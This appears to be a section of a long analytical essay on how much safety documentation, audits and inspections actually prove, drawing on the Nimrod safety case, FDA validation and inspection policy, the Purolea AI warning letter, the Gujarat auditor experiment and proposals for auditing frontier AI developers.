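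Some people who produce these documents seem unsure what the documents are for. In *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) found that safety professionals concentrated on administration, demonstrating safety to others and showing that the organization valued it. The professionals found it difficult to change physical conditions and often could not state an objective for their own tasks.

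Rae told the inspectors that very little specific evidence linked safety work to safer work, but he thought that safety work sometimes made a large difference and that people could not reliably tell when. Rae and Provan also think a company may need safety work that prevents no injuries, because without it the company could not persuade outsiders to let it operate.

### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had reached a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that had no automatic fire suppression. Design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989 had created the danger. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

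The aircraft had a safety case, a document meant to identify potentially catastrophic hazards and show how the operator would control them. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*.

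*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a reprint of the review's summary, describes how the fatal fire hazard, H73, went uncorrected. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and H73 was both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully and later classed H73 as "tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

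The Nimrod had flown for 30 years, and Haddon-Cave thought a widespread assumption that it was "safe anyway" had undermined its safety case. The people involved treated the safety case as paperwork. When reviewers start from that belief, a dangerous aircraft is about as likely to get a favorable report as a safe one, so the report has a multiplier close to one.

The Nimrod is an imperfect test of the second premise because the reports contained many factual errors and BAE Systems misled its customer. The reports do seem to have shown the open hazards, since Haddon-Cave blames two organizations for not reading them. He also concluded that a careful safety case would have caught the fire risk and prevented the loss. And one crash cannot show how many others safety cases have prevented. The Nimrod is good evidence that a long, expensive file can exist alongside an uncontrolled fatal hazard,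 but not that safety cases in general fail.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed a dozen common weaknesses in military safety cases. Auditors checked the process and neglected the substance, and safety case writers set out to argue that equipment was safe when they should have asked what could make it unsafe. He noted that Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard similar criticism years earlier from a former railway inspector, who said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

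Haddon-Cave still wanted the military to keep safety cases. He recommended shorter documents called "risk cases", written inside the services with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. At RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, no one had helped with the aircraft's original safety case, and very few knew it existed. A later British military manual, MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on these pitfalls.

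### From three batches to continued monitoring

Under the drug industry's three-batch rule, a faulty process could pass by chance. If a process spoils a fixed share of its batches at random, the chance that n batches in a row will pass is (1 − share)ⁿ.

| True share of bad batches | Chance that 3 in a row pass | Chance that 30 in a row pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 21% |
| 10% | 73% | 4% |
| 20% | 51% | 0.1% |
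| 50% | 13% | Almost zero |

A process that ruins one batch in ten would pass a three-batch study almost three times in four. The study could be even weaker because staff may take special care when they know a batch is for validation.

In its 2011 guidance, the FDA warned that concentrating on qualification batches without understanding the process might not give adequate assurance of quality. It advised manufacturers to find the sources of variation, measure it, learn how it affects the product and control it in proportion to the risk. The agency based this advice on regulations that already required firms to review product data periodically and, where possible, to derive limits for each production step from earlier averages and variability. The legal duties were largely the same, but the FDA now expected stronger evidence that firms were meeting them.

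Continued monitoring also uses more of the information in each measurement. The clopidogrel tablets passed at any average weight from about 296 to 314 mg. Suppose the average starts at the 305 mg target and a worn part adds 1 mg every month. A plant that records only "pass" or "fail" would record nine months of passes and then a failure. If the plant charted the weights, an engineer could notice the trend within a few months and replace the part while every tablet was still acceptable.

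The FDA now lets each manufacturer judge whether it understands its process well enough to start selling. An inspector will find that judgment harder to dispute than a count of three batches.

The effect of the guidance is hard to isolate. According to ISPE's *FDA's 2011 Process Validation Guidance* (2024), the guidance drew on international guidelines from 2005 and 2008, and companies were already adopting a related approach to drug development when it appeared. Improvements since 2011 could have come from the guidance, the earlier guidelines, or that approach.

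### Matching software tests to risk

Medical device makers must validate the software they use to run production and manage quality. The FDA has tried to reduce the documentation for this software while improving the testing. It published draft guidance in September 2022 and a final version on September 24, 2025. The current version, the FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), dates from February 3, the day after a revised device quality regulation took effect. It covers software used to make devices but not the software inside them. It is not binding and does not apply to drug makers, although the FDA consulted its drug center.

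The guidance is based on the principle that validation should be no more burdensome than the risk requires. A manufacturer first identifies what each software function is for, then considers what would happen if it failed. There are only two risk categories (Clinical Leader, 2026). A function has high process risk if its failure could foreseeably make the device unsafe, and every other function is in the lower category.

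An imaginary company makes infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's vein. It uses one program to measure leakage from each finished pump and accept or reject the pump, and another to assign training courses to employees and record who has completed them.

| | Leak-test program (high risk) | Training program (lower risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Possible result of a failure | A leaking pump reaches a patient | An employee's training is overdue until a supervisor notices |
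| Old approach | A step-by-step script, a screenshot of each step, and signatures from a tester and a reviewer | The same |
| Tests under the new approach | Scripted tests just above and below the leak limit, plus deliberate faults such as an unplugged sensor or a power cut | A check of the supplier's own testing, and a short session in which a tester tries the main functions without a script |
| Record under the new approach | The intended use, the reason for the risk rating, the script, every result, the tester's name and the program's own log | The intended use, the reason for the risk rating, a summary of what the tester tried and found, and the tester's name |

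Suppose the leak-test program treats a missing signal as zero leakage, so it accepts the pump when the sensor is unplugged. Under the old approach, a tester could run 30 normal measurements, paste in 30 screenshots and never find this fault. One test with the sensor unplugged would expose it. If the firm spends less time taking screenshots of the training program's menus, it has more time to think of such tests.

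Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes computer software assurance guidance for production and quality system software* reports that the FDA encourages manufacturers to rely on system logs and audit trails instead of screenshots or copies of results that the software already holds. This saves time and should also produce better evidence, because a properly protected log includes failed runs that a tester could choose not to capture.

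The FDA's older software guidance already encouraged a risk-based approach, so manufacturers may be partly responsible for the excess documentation. A firm that fears inspection has reason to document everything, because an inspector can more easily criticize a missing record than a gap in the firm's reasoning.

Supporters of the new approach often claim that validation staff spent most of their time on documents. The Food and Drug Law Institute's *Advancing the Transition to Computer Software Assurance* describes a move away from "documenting extensive testing" and calls the old process time-consuming and burdensome, but gives no figure for the share of working hours spent on documents. In explaining why it acted, the FDA cites meetings with manufacturers, site visits and comparisons with other industries, and reports that manufacturers wanted clearer expectations and a more flexible process.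 This is good evidence that the complaint was common, but it doesn't measure how staff spent their time. The ethnography by Provan and colleagues supports a similar complaint about safety professionals, who do a different job.

Even a careful time study would be hard to interpret, because a timesheet might record some of the most useful validation work as documentation. For example, an engineer might spend a morning deciding how to make the leak tester fail and writing the ideas into a protocol.

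The new approach also depends heavily on the manufacturer's risk rating. The Nimrod team rated a catastrophic fire hazard "tolerable". A device maker that makes a similar mistake will now test the function less and keep a less detailed record, so an outsider will be less likely to notice the error.

### Purolea

Purolea Cosmetics Lab made homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, including Dermveda Extra Strength Shingles Relief and a similar treatment for genital herpes. Neither had FDA approval. The FDA inspected the plant from October 28 to 30, 2025, and sent a warning letter on April 2, 2026.

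The FDA's letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) reports that an investigator saw insects, filth and leaves in several areas. A loading door opened directly from the manufacturing area to the outside. Purolea had released finished products without testing them for microbes. It had not adequately tested its ingredients, including some at high risk of a type of contamination that has caused fatal poisonings worldwide. It relied on its suppliers' certificates without checking that their tests were reliable. Its quality unit did not make sure that anyone reviewed batch records before the drugs went on sale.

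Purolea told the investigators that it had used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents had written its drug specifications, procedures and master production records (the instructions for making each product). The FDA found that the firm had not reviewed these documents for accuracy and compliance, and cited the rule that makes the quality unit responsible for approving procedures and specifications.

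The investigators also found that Purolea had sold its drugs without validating the manufacturing process. When they pointed this out, the company said it had not known that validation was required, because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

Purolea had stopped production by the time of the letter, but some of its unexpired products were still on the market. The FDA asked how the company would verify that these products met their specifications. It also found the company's earlier reply to the inspection inadequate because it lacked supporting documents and evidence of corrections. If Purolea resumes production using AI agents, an authorized person in its quality unit must review and clear their output.

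DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) describes the letter as the first time the FDA had cited a drug maker for improper reliance on AI. In *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), a lawyer said the letter did not mean the agency opposed AI. The FDA's software assurance guidance supports that reading, since it offers device makers a way to validate AI tools for use in production.

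The letter is weaker evidence about AI-written documents than some headlines suggest. The FDA did not identify a specific error in Purolea's specifications or procedures. Even if a consultant had written excellent ones, the company would still have shipped untested products from a plant with insects in it. The AI agents seem to have done the most harm as a source of legal advice, because the company trusted them to know its duties.

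The FDA's remedy also depends on a competent reviewer. Purolea's quality unit was already failing to ensure that people reviewed batch records, and the company did not know that process validation was mandatory. If that unit had signed each AI-written procedure, it would not have noticed the gap unless someone there had learned the rules.

### How much a long file is worth now

Purolea's case suggests that if a machine can write a plausible set of quality documents in an afternoon, the size of a firm's files is no longer evidence of its effort. The formula for test results applies here too. If 80% of careful firms and 20% of careless ones could once produce a 200-page validation file, seeing one would have multiplied the odds that a firm was careful by four. If cheap AI raises both figures to 95%, the multiplier falls to one.

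This is probably right about length, although length was already an unreliable sign before AI. Haddon-Cave complained that people who wrote safety cases padded them to justify their invoices and give them a "thud factor". The Nimrod file had cost hundreds of thousands of pounds, and its length reassured people who had not read it. With AI, companies that could never have afforded such a long file can produce one and get the same reassurance.

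But the inference applies to only part of a file. A fluent account of a firm's commitment to quality now takes almost no effort to write, while a table of drug content from ten points in a blender still requires someone to take ten samples and run an instrument. An AI agent could invent the numbers, but that would be falsification, and an investigator could check them against the instrument's log and the remaining powder. As prose becomes easier to produce, raw data and physical samples become relatively more valuable as evidence.

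AI could also reduce the effort of reading reports. Two organizations failed to read BAE Systems' reports properly, and software could have listed within minutes the hazards still marked "open". Someone would still have had to act on the list, but claiming that the work was finished would have been harder.

### Writing the plan before the results

The case for documentation is strongest when staff write the protocol before they test. Without a protocol, they can choose the standard after seeing the data, and may do so without meaning to deceive anyone.

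Suppose a bad product has a 10% chance of passing each of five reasonable, independent tests. If the protocol names one test, the product passes 10% of the time. If staff can run all five and then decide which one matters, its chance of passing at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Committing to one test in writing therefore makes a pass about four times as informative with the same instruments.

Writing can also improve the thinking behind a test. Despite his criticism, Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" as a structure for analyzing risk, provided people use them to help them think.

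Planning a poor test in advance does not make it informative. A drug maker could write a flawless protocol for testing three batches, follow it exactly and still have a 73% chance of approving a process that spoils one batch in ten. Before signing a protocol, the quality unit would need to ask how often a bad process would pass the test, as well as whether the acceptance criteria are clear.

The benefit to thinking also depends on who writes the document. At the Ladbroke Grove inquiry, an assistant chief inspector of railways said from personal experience that using outside consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective", while senior executives said they had been surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions were. This is testimony, not a controlled comparison, but the Nimrod and Purolea cases fit it. The Nimrod's crews and engineers had no part in its safety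 case, and Purolea had AI agents write procedures that its staff did not properly review. A protocol written by a contractor or an AI agent can still set the pass mark in advance, but the people who run the process will not have had to work out how it could fail.

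## Inspectors, auditors and advance notice

The FDA learned about the insects at Purolea because its investigators went there. The company's AI-written procedures could not have revealed them. The argument for documentation depends on such visits because its third premise is that someone independent of the firm checks the record. Drug plants have inspectors and many other industries have auditors, so there is usually someone to check. Whether they find and report problems depends on how much they can see and whether reporting would lose them business.

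### Up to twelve weeks to prepare

American drug plants almost never know when FDA investigators are coming, but foreign plants usually have. *Drug Safety* (Denigan-Macauley, 2019), testimony to Congress from its investigative agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported that investigators who traveled from the United States generally gave foreign plants about 12 weeks' notice. Investigators based in the FDA's India and China offices gave five days or less, but they took part in only 10% of inspections in India and 27% in China. The law did not require notice. FDA officials said they gave it to avoid wasted trips, get the plant's help with travel arrangements and keep investigators safe.

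The GAO interviewed 18 investigators who worked on foreign inspections. Fourteen saw drawbacks in giving notice, mainly that a plant could fix its problems before anyone arrived, and 12 generally preferred surprise visits. In twelve weeks, a plant can clean its production rooms and write the procedures the investigator will ask to see.

Some investigators said they could still find serious violations on an announced visit, for example by checking the audit trails of electronic records. This suggests that notice does the most harm where a plant keeps paper records or has switched off its audit trails. A plant can clean a dirty floor in a day but would find it hard to fill a gap in a two-year-old log without leaving a trace. Three investigators also saw some advantages in notice. For example, it gives a plant time to gather the right documents and staff for a visit before the FDA approves a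 new drug.

The plants also controlled much of what investigators heard. The FDA generally did not send translators abroad, so investigators relied on a plant employee or on a translator or consultant the plant had hired. Fourteen of the 18 investigators had concerns about this. One went to a Chinese plant that had promised English-speaking staff, found none, and interviewed workers through a phone app. Another said hired consultants sometimes seemed to be coaching the company during the inspection.

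Investigators had little time to resolve such doubts. The FDA's foreign inspection specialists did two or three inspections back to back on three-week trips, and one specialist said that an investigator would have to find something really bad to justify staying longer. From fiscal 2012 to 2018, investigators worked alone on 77% of foreign inspections.

Nobody has yet measured how much the plants' translators conceal. According to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), the FDA designed a trial in mainland China that would use State Department interpreters on 34 to 119 inspections. The follow-up to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2022) reports that the FDA told the GAO in July 2025 that it could not start the trial without more resources.

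### The same Indian plants without notice

One investigator told the GAO in 2019 that no data showed whether surprise inspections worked better. Congress then directed the FDA to run a pilot program, and by April 2022 surprise visits were under way in India, according to RAPS's *Unannounced FDA inspections have started in India, not China*. In the pilot, a visit counts as unannounced if the plant gets 72 hours' notice or less, and some plants get less than an hour. Plants in the comparison group get at least eight weeks.

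In *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*, Ball (2025) described a study of the pilot's data that he did with Zachary Wright, John Gray and In Joon Noh. Their working paper, *Preannounced Regulatory Inspections*, compares the results of the FDA's unannounced inspections of Indian plants during the pilot with those of earlier, announced inspections at the same plants. The odds of an OAI, the worst outcome, were nearly 250% higher without notice.

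Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A 10% chance means odds of 10 to 90, or 0.11. An increase of 250% makes the new odds 3.5 times the old ones, or 0.39, which is a chance of 28%. For any starting chance p, the formula is:

chance without notice = 3.5p ÷ (1 + 2.5p)

| Chance of an OAI with notice | Chance without notice |
|---|---|
| 5% | 16% |
| 8% | 23% |
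| 10% | 28% |
| 20% | 47% |
| 30% | 60% |

These baselines are illustrations, since Ball did not give the senators the actual rates. The 8% row is probably the most realistic, because 8% of the FDA's foreign drug inspections from fiscal 2012 to 2018 ended in an OAI. A reader who mistook odds for probability would think that a 10% chance had risen to 35%, and a 30% chance to an impossible 105%.

Comparing each plant with itself controls for lasting differences between plants, such as what they make or who owns them, but not for changes over time, and much changed between the two sets of visits. During the pandemic, FDA inspections of Indian drug plants fell from 305 in fiscal 2019 to nine in fiscal 2021. Some plants may have become worse while inspections were rare.

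The FDA's reasons for visiting plants also changed. The share of all its drug inspections, domestic and foreign, that ended in an OAI rose from 13% in fiscal 2019 to 30% in fiscal 2021. The odds of an OAI therefore nearly tripled before the pilot began. FDA documents suggest that the agency was making more visits in response to specific problems. The share returned to roughly its old level in fiscal 2023, so this shift cannot explain all of the pilot's results, but it shows that the choice of plants alone can produce a change nearly as large as the one Ball reported.

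How the FDA picked plants for the pilot therefore matters, but Ball did not tell the committee this or how many plants the comparison covered. If the agency chose plants it had recently begun to suspect, more of them would have failed even with notice. If it chose plants with clean recent records, some of those records would have been clean by luck, and the next inspection would tend to look worse with or without notice. If it chose plants that had just repaired serious faults, fewer would have failed, which would hide some of the benefit of surprise.

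The surprise visits also had more staff because the FDA sent two investigators on each one for safety. Two people are likely to find more problems than one person.

The pilot allows a better comparison, between announced and unannounced inspections from the same years. This would remove the effect of the pandemic, though not the effect of sending a second investigator. By May 2024 the FDA had started 94 unannounced and 20 announced inspections in India, and it planned about 250 of each across India and China. FDA officials expected the final evaluation to take several years.

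Until then, 250% is best treated as a rough estimate of an effect that is probably real. According to Eban, short-notice inspections in India in 2014 and 2015 raised the OAI rate by almost 60%. That would raise a 10% chance to only about 16%. The two figures differ a lot in size, but both are increases, and investigators' accounts of how plants prepare support them.

An effect even half as large would change a plant's incentives. Suppose that 28% of Indian plants have violations serious enough for an OAI, and that surprise visits would catch all of these plants but announced visits would catch only 10% of all plants. Announced visits would then miss almost two-thirds of the bad plants. In fiscal 2023 the FDA inspected Indian plants 212 times and counted 592 plants there, which is roughly one visit per plant every three years. A bad plant's chance of getting caught in a given year would be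 about 36% if every visit were a surprise and 13% if every visit were announced. To deter a company that looks only at money, the penalty would have to be about three times the yearly cost of doing the work properly if all visits were surprises, and about eight times if all were announced.

### The FDA's shift to surprise inspections

Without waiting for the final evaluation, the FDA said on May 6, 2025, that it would expand surprise inspections of foreign plants. The announcement came a day after an executive order on drug manufacturing, Eglovitch and Mezher (2025) reported in *FDA to expand unannounced foreign inspections after Trump executive order*. The FDA also said it would clarify its policies so that investigators refuse lodging and transport arranged by the companies they inspect. The agency's commissioner called the old system a double standard that favored foreign firms.

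Miller and Zeta, in *Investing in FDA’s Inspectional Enterprise*, give figures for the FDA's two offices in Asia:

| Office | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026, part of the year |
|---|---|---|
| India | 47% of 139 inspections unannounced | 87% of 76 |
| China | 19% of 192 inspections unannounced | 61% of 114 |

These percentages correspond to about 65 surprise visits in India in all of fiscal 2025 and 66 in part of fiscal 2026. The share there has risen so far mainly because the office made fewer announced visits. In China, the number of surprise visits roughly doubled, from about 36 to 70.

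Surprise visits use scarce staff. The FDA's vacant drug investigator posts rose from 25 in November 2021 to 51 in June 2024, and the agency carried out 36% fewer drug inspections in fiscal 2023 than in fiscal 2019. Some surprise visits also fail. One pilot team in India arrived to find the plant had gone out of business, and another learned that the plant was on import alert and not ready for an inspection.

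Surprise inspections can still be worth the extra staff. With enough staff for 100 solo visits, the FDA could make 100 announced inspections and, at the illustrative 10% rate, find ten plants with the worst violations. The same staff working in pairs could make 50 surprise visits and, at 28%, find 14. But 50 plants would go without a visit, so whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much surprise raises the detection rate. The expansion may make that effect harder to measure, because the pilot needs about 250 announced visits for comparison.

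### Auditors in Gujarat

Unlike FDA investigators, private auditors are usually paid by the plants they audit. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered yearly environmental audits of highly polluting plants. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its air and water pollution in three seasons and reported to the state regulator. The scheme's written safeguards required auditors to renew their certification every two years and limited them to three years in a row at any one plant. Auditors could also lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

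*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that when the study began, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were apparently selling reports without taking all the measurements.

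The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly chose about half of the 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges visited without notice, usually within a couple of weeks, and repeated 20% of the readings. In the second year, fees ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, and auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' more closely.

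The other plants kept the old system, and toward the end of the second year the engineers rechecked some of them too. The legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys, one of the pollutants, was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded it, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors had placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, presumably because a narrow pass looked more believable than a very low reading. The engineers found only 19% in that range.

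Across all pollutants, 29% of auditors' readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut that share by about 80%, to between 5% and 6%. Some audit firms, including 15 in the second year, worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules. The improvement therefore cannot be due to more honest firms taking the better-paid work.

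About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few very high readings at plants under the old system account for part of that difference, which shrinks to 0.11 when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings. Most of the improvement was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

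So the dirtiest plants polluted less, but few began complying with the limits. Duflo and colleagues think this is because of how the regulator responded to violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities less than 10% of the time when its inspectors found pollution slightly above a limit, but more than 70% of the time when they found more than ten times the limit. Accurate audits seem to have changed behavior mainly at plants that could expect a severe response.

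The researchers chose at random which plants got the new rules, so the experiment is good evidence that the whole package worked. It cannot show how much each of assigning auditors at random, paying them centrally and rechecking their work contributed, because those plants got all three together. The accuracy bonus is a partial exception, since it started a year later. Reported pollution at these plants had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, which suggests that auditors became more candid. But the researchers did not randomize the timing, so something else that changed at the start of that year could have caused the jump.

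Duflo and colleagues also doubt that every part of the reform would work alone. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency is still valuable to an auditor, even when someone rechecks the readings. If auditors are paid more but nobody rechecks their readings, they can keep the money and go on inventing numbers. Copying only the cheapest part of the reform might therefore bring little of the benefit.

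The experiment lasted two years, and with more time the rechecking engineers might have started to collude with auditors. The rechecks were unannounced, but plants under both systems knew when their auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls properly that day. The researchers put the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at about $7,300, though they call these estimates far from definitive.

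### Access to AI laboratories

In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited firm hired its own auditor. Outside reviews of AI developers generally work in a similar way. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that when developers share unpublished information with outside assessors, they typically do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes.

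These terms affect how much a favorable review is worth. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has reviewed risk reports that laboratories wrote about their own models. A reviewer who sees only the report can find errors in its reasoning but not tests that the laboratory left out. A useful review would therefore state which logs, models and staff the reviewer had access to, and whether the laboratory had approved the text.

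Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to much more, including the inside of the model, the training process, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies:

| Level | What the audit can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best existing practice, and the proposed starting point for frontier AI |
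| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more unpublished information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Risks across the company, with still fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company is not deceiving the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

By this scale, even the best outside audit of an AI laboratory cannot yet rule out serious deception by the company. An AAL-1 audit would be poorly equipped to catch a company that behaved like Ranbaxy, whose reports looked acceptable until Thakur's staff compared them with the raw data.

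Laboratories have good reasons to limit access. Anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could steal them or have their account used by a thief. Test results may contain instructions for a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Training methods are commercial secrets, and an auditor who works for several developers could pass them from one to another. Brundage and colleagues accept that many of these details are legitimately confidential, which is one reason they think published documents cannot be enough.

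They reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict agreements. A few members of an audit team could examine the most sensitive material at the laboratory, and AI tools could summarize material that no outsider may see directly. The public could get a redacted report, while the board and sometimes a regulator received the full one. Drug regulation also combines access with secrecy. FDA investigators can read a plant's internal files, yet Ball notes that the agency treats even the location where a drug is made as confidential.

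Stolen model weights probably pose a more serious risk than a leaked tablet recipe, so AI laboratories have a stronger case than drug makers for controlling access to the product. Their case for restricting access to other evidence is weaker, because an auditor can check whether a laboratory ran every test it promised by reading its logs and interviewing its staff, without taking a copy of the model.

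Some supporters of auditing work for organizations that could gain work or influence if demand for audits grew. The contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* include people at METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models, at UL Solutions, which tests products, and at the AI Underwriting Company. This doesn't make their argument wrong, and the paper warns that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". But it is a reason to give more weight to the Gujarat results, which come from measured behavior, than to auditors' opinions that more auditing is needed.

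Several of the paper's recommendations address the same problems as the Gujarat reform:

| Gujarat experiment | Closest proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing* |
|---|---|
| Researchers assigned auditors at random | Standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor |
| A central fund paid a flat fee | Disclosure of financial ties, and urgent work on other ways to pay |
| Independent engineers repeated 20% of readings without notice | A supervisory body that can hold auditors to account, for example by revoking accreditation |
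| More accurate auditors earned more | Public assessments of the quality of audits and auditors |

The AI proposals are milder. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to look for a lenient auditor, but an auditor chosen by the company would still have a reason to please it. However, Brundage and colleagues go further than the experiment on timing. They want automated monitoring between audits, new reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and conclusions that expire when the facts behind them change.

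Continuous monitoring would also help with the problem of advance notice, which takes an unusual form in AI testing. A developer that schedules an assessment can choose which version of the model the assessor sees and which safeguards are running. If the model is public, the assessor could later repeat some tests through an ordinary customer account, without telling the developer. This would be a fairly cheap equivalent of the surprise rechecks in Gujarat. It would not work for models that a company uses only internally, which an assessor would need a right to access.

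### The White House accord

The largest American developers have promised to hire outside auditors. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. The commitments are voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them. On December 3, the White House said that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters.

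A company that promises to hire an auditor normally chooses and pays that auditor. Unless further terms change this, the six companies will have the same kind of relationship with their auditors that Gujarat's plants had before the experiment. The promise does not by itself entitle an auditor to see raw test results, unreleased models or internal messages. It also does not settle who receives the full report or stop a company from replacing an auditor whose report is unfavorable.

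Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The companies will therefore have to choose their auditors, and perhaps agree on access and fees, before those standards are settled. An auditor could use the company's own framework in the meantime, but would then be testing the company against promises it wrote itself.

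AI audit firms may have more to lose than Gujarat's auditors did, since a firm that approved a dangerous model would attract worldwide attention. Duflo and colleagues point out that reputation gives auditors a stronger reason to be accurate when a few large firms dominate the market, but they add that recent American experience suggests reputation is not enough without a regulator watching the auditors. The EU's AI Office can evaluate models itself, so it could repeat some of an auditor's tests.

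## Penalties for failed records

When an outside checker finds a record of a test that nobody ran, the company loses something only if a regulator, a court or its customers act. The argument for documentation holds only if that loss is large enough to change what the company does next time.

### The firm's choice

A firm that cares only about money will test honestly when the extra cost, c, is less than the chance of getting caught, p, times the resulting loss, L:

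c < p × L

Besides laboratory time, c includes the failed batches that an honest plant has to throw away. Plants with the worst processes therefore have the highest c and gain the most from false records. L includes fines, sales lost to an import ban, and lost customers.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that honest testing costs a plant $3 million a year more than faking the results. Inspectors have a 30% chance of catching the fakery in any year, and an import ban would cost the plant $20 million in American sales. The expected loss from faking is 0.3 × $20 million, or $6 million, so honest testing is cheaper. If officials would exempt the plant's best-selling drug from the ban, the ban would cost the plant only $8 million, and the expected loss would fall to $2.4 million. Faking would then be cheaper, even though inspectors are just as likely to catch it.

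Managers don't precisely weigh the gains from falsifying records against the likely penalty. Some care about patients or fear prison, and many probably misjudge their chance of getting caught. Late penalties also deter less, because a manager who falsifies data today may expect to leave before the company has to pay. Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million almost nine years after Thakur began comparing its records.

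### FDA warning letters in fiscal 2025

The FDA's drug center sent 50% more warning letters in fiscal 2025 than in the year before, its compliance director, Jill Furman, said in a talk reported in *FDA official* (Eglovitch, 2025). Only 35% of the letters concerned manufacturing practice. Another 22% went to telehealth companies that made false claims about compounded drugs, which pharmacies mix themselves. Unapproved or misbranded drugs accounted for 18% and clinical research for 5%. The remaining 20% are unexplained.

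The 50% rise in letters does not show that the FDA became tougher on drug plants. For every 100 letters the center sent in fiscal 2024, it sent 150 in fiscal 2025, including about 53 on manufacturing and 33 on telehealth. Manufacturing letters increased only if there were fewer than 53 among the earlier 100. If the center had sent hardly any telehealth letters before, they could account for as much as two-thirds of the increase.

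Other totals cover different letters or periods, so they could all be correct, but the differences between them do not show a trend. The 85 letters that Pazhayattil and colleagues reviewed went only to makers of finished drugs and cover most of calendar 2025, while fiscal 2025 ran from October 2024 through September 2025. If the center also sent roughly 85 manufacturing letters in that fiscal year, its total for all subjects would have been about 240. Ameri's 60 manufacturing letters are from an earlier period that ended in May 2024. Totals for the whole FDA are larger because they include letters about food, tobacco and medical devices.

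A warning letter also carries no fine, only the risk of a later loss. An import alert imposes a loss itself, so the number of import alerts may be a better indicator of deterrence. The FDA issued 126 import alerts in fiscal 2025, which Furman called a significant increase.

### Import alerts and shortage exemptions

An import alert can keep a plant's drugs off the American market until the plant convinces the FDA that it has fixed its problems. The lost sales could cost a plant that sells mainly to the United States more than any likely fine, but a plant with few American customers would lose much less.

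The loss also depends on whether the FDA makes exceptions. In *Testimony of Dinesh S Thakur*, Thakur (2026) told a Senate committee in June that the agency is flexible when a plant with a history of violations makes a medically necessary drug and has a large share of the market. He cited an investigation by the news organization ProPublica, which found that a group inside the FDA had exempted such drugs from import bans despite warnings from the agency's inspectors. The FDA's files held more than 600 complaints about exempted drugs from three factories, including reports of about 70 hospitalizations and nine deaths. These complaints do not establish that the drugs caused the harm.

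Some exemptions make sense because a patient who cannot get a cancer drug may be in more danger than one who takes a drug from a plant with unreliable records. But exemptions reduce the penalty most for the companies that patients depend on most. A plant that makes 5% of a drug's supply can expect a full ban, while one that makes 60% can hope for an exemption. If companies know this in advance, a large market share protects them from the consequences of bad records. Thakur argues that manufacturers can then treat getting caught as an ordinary business expense.

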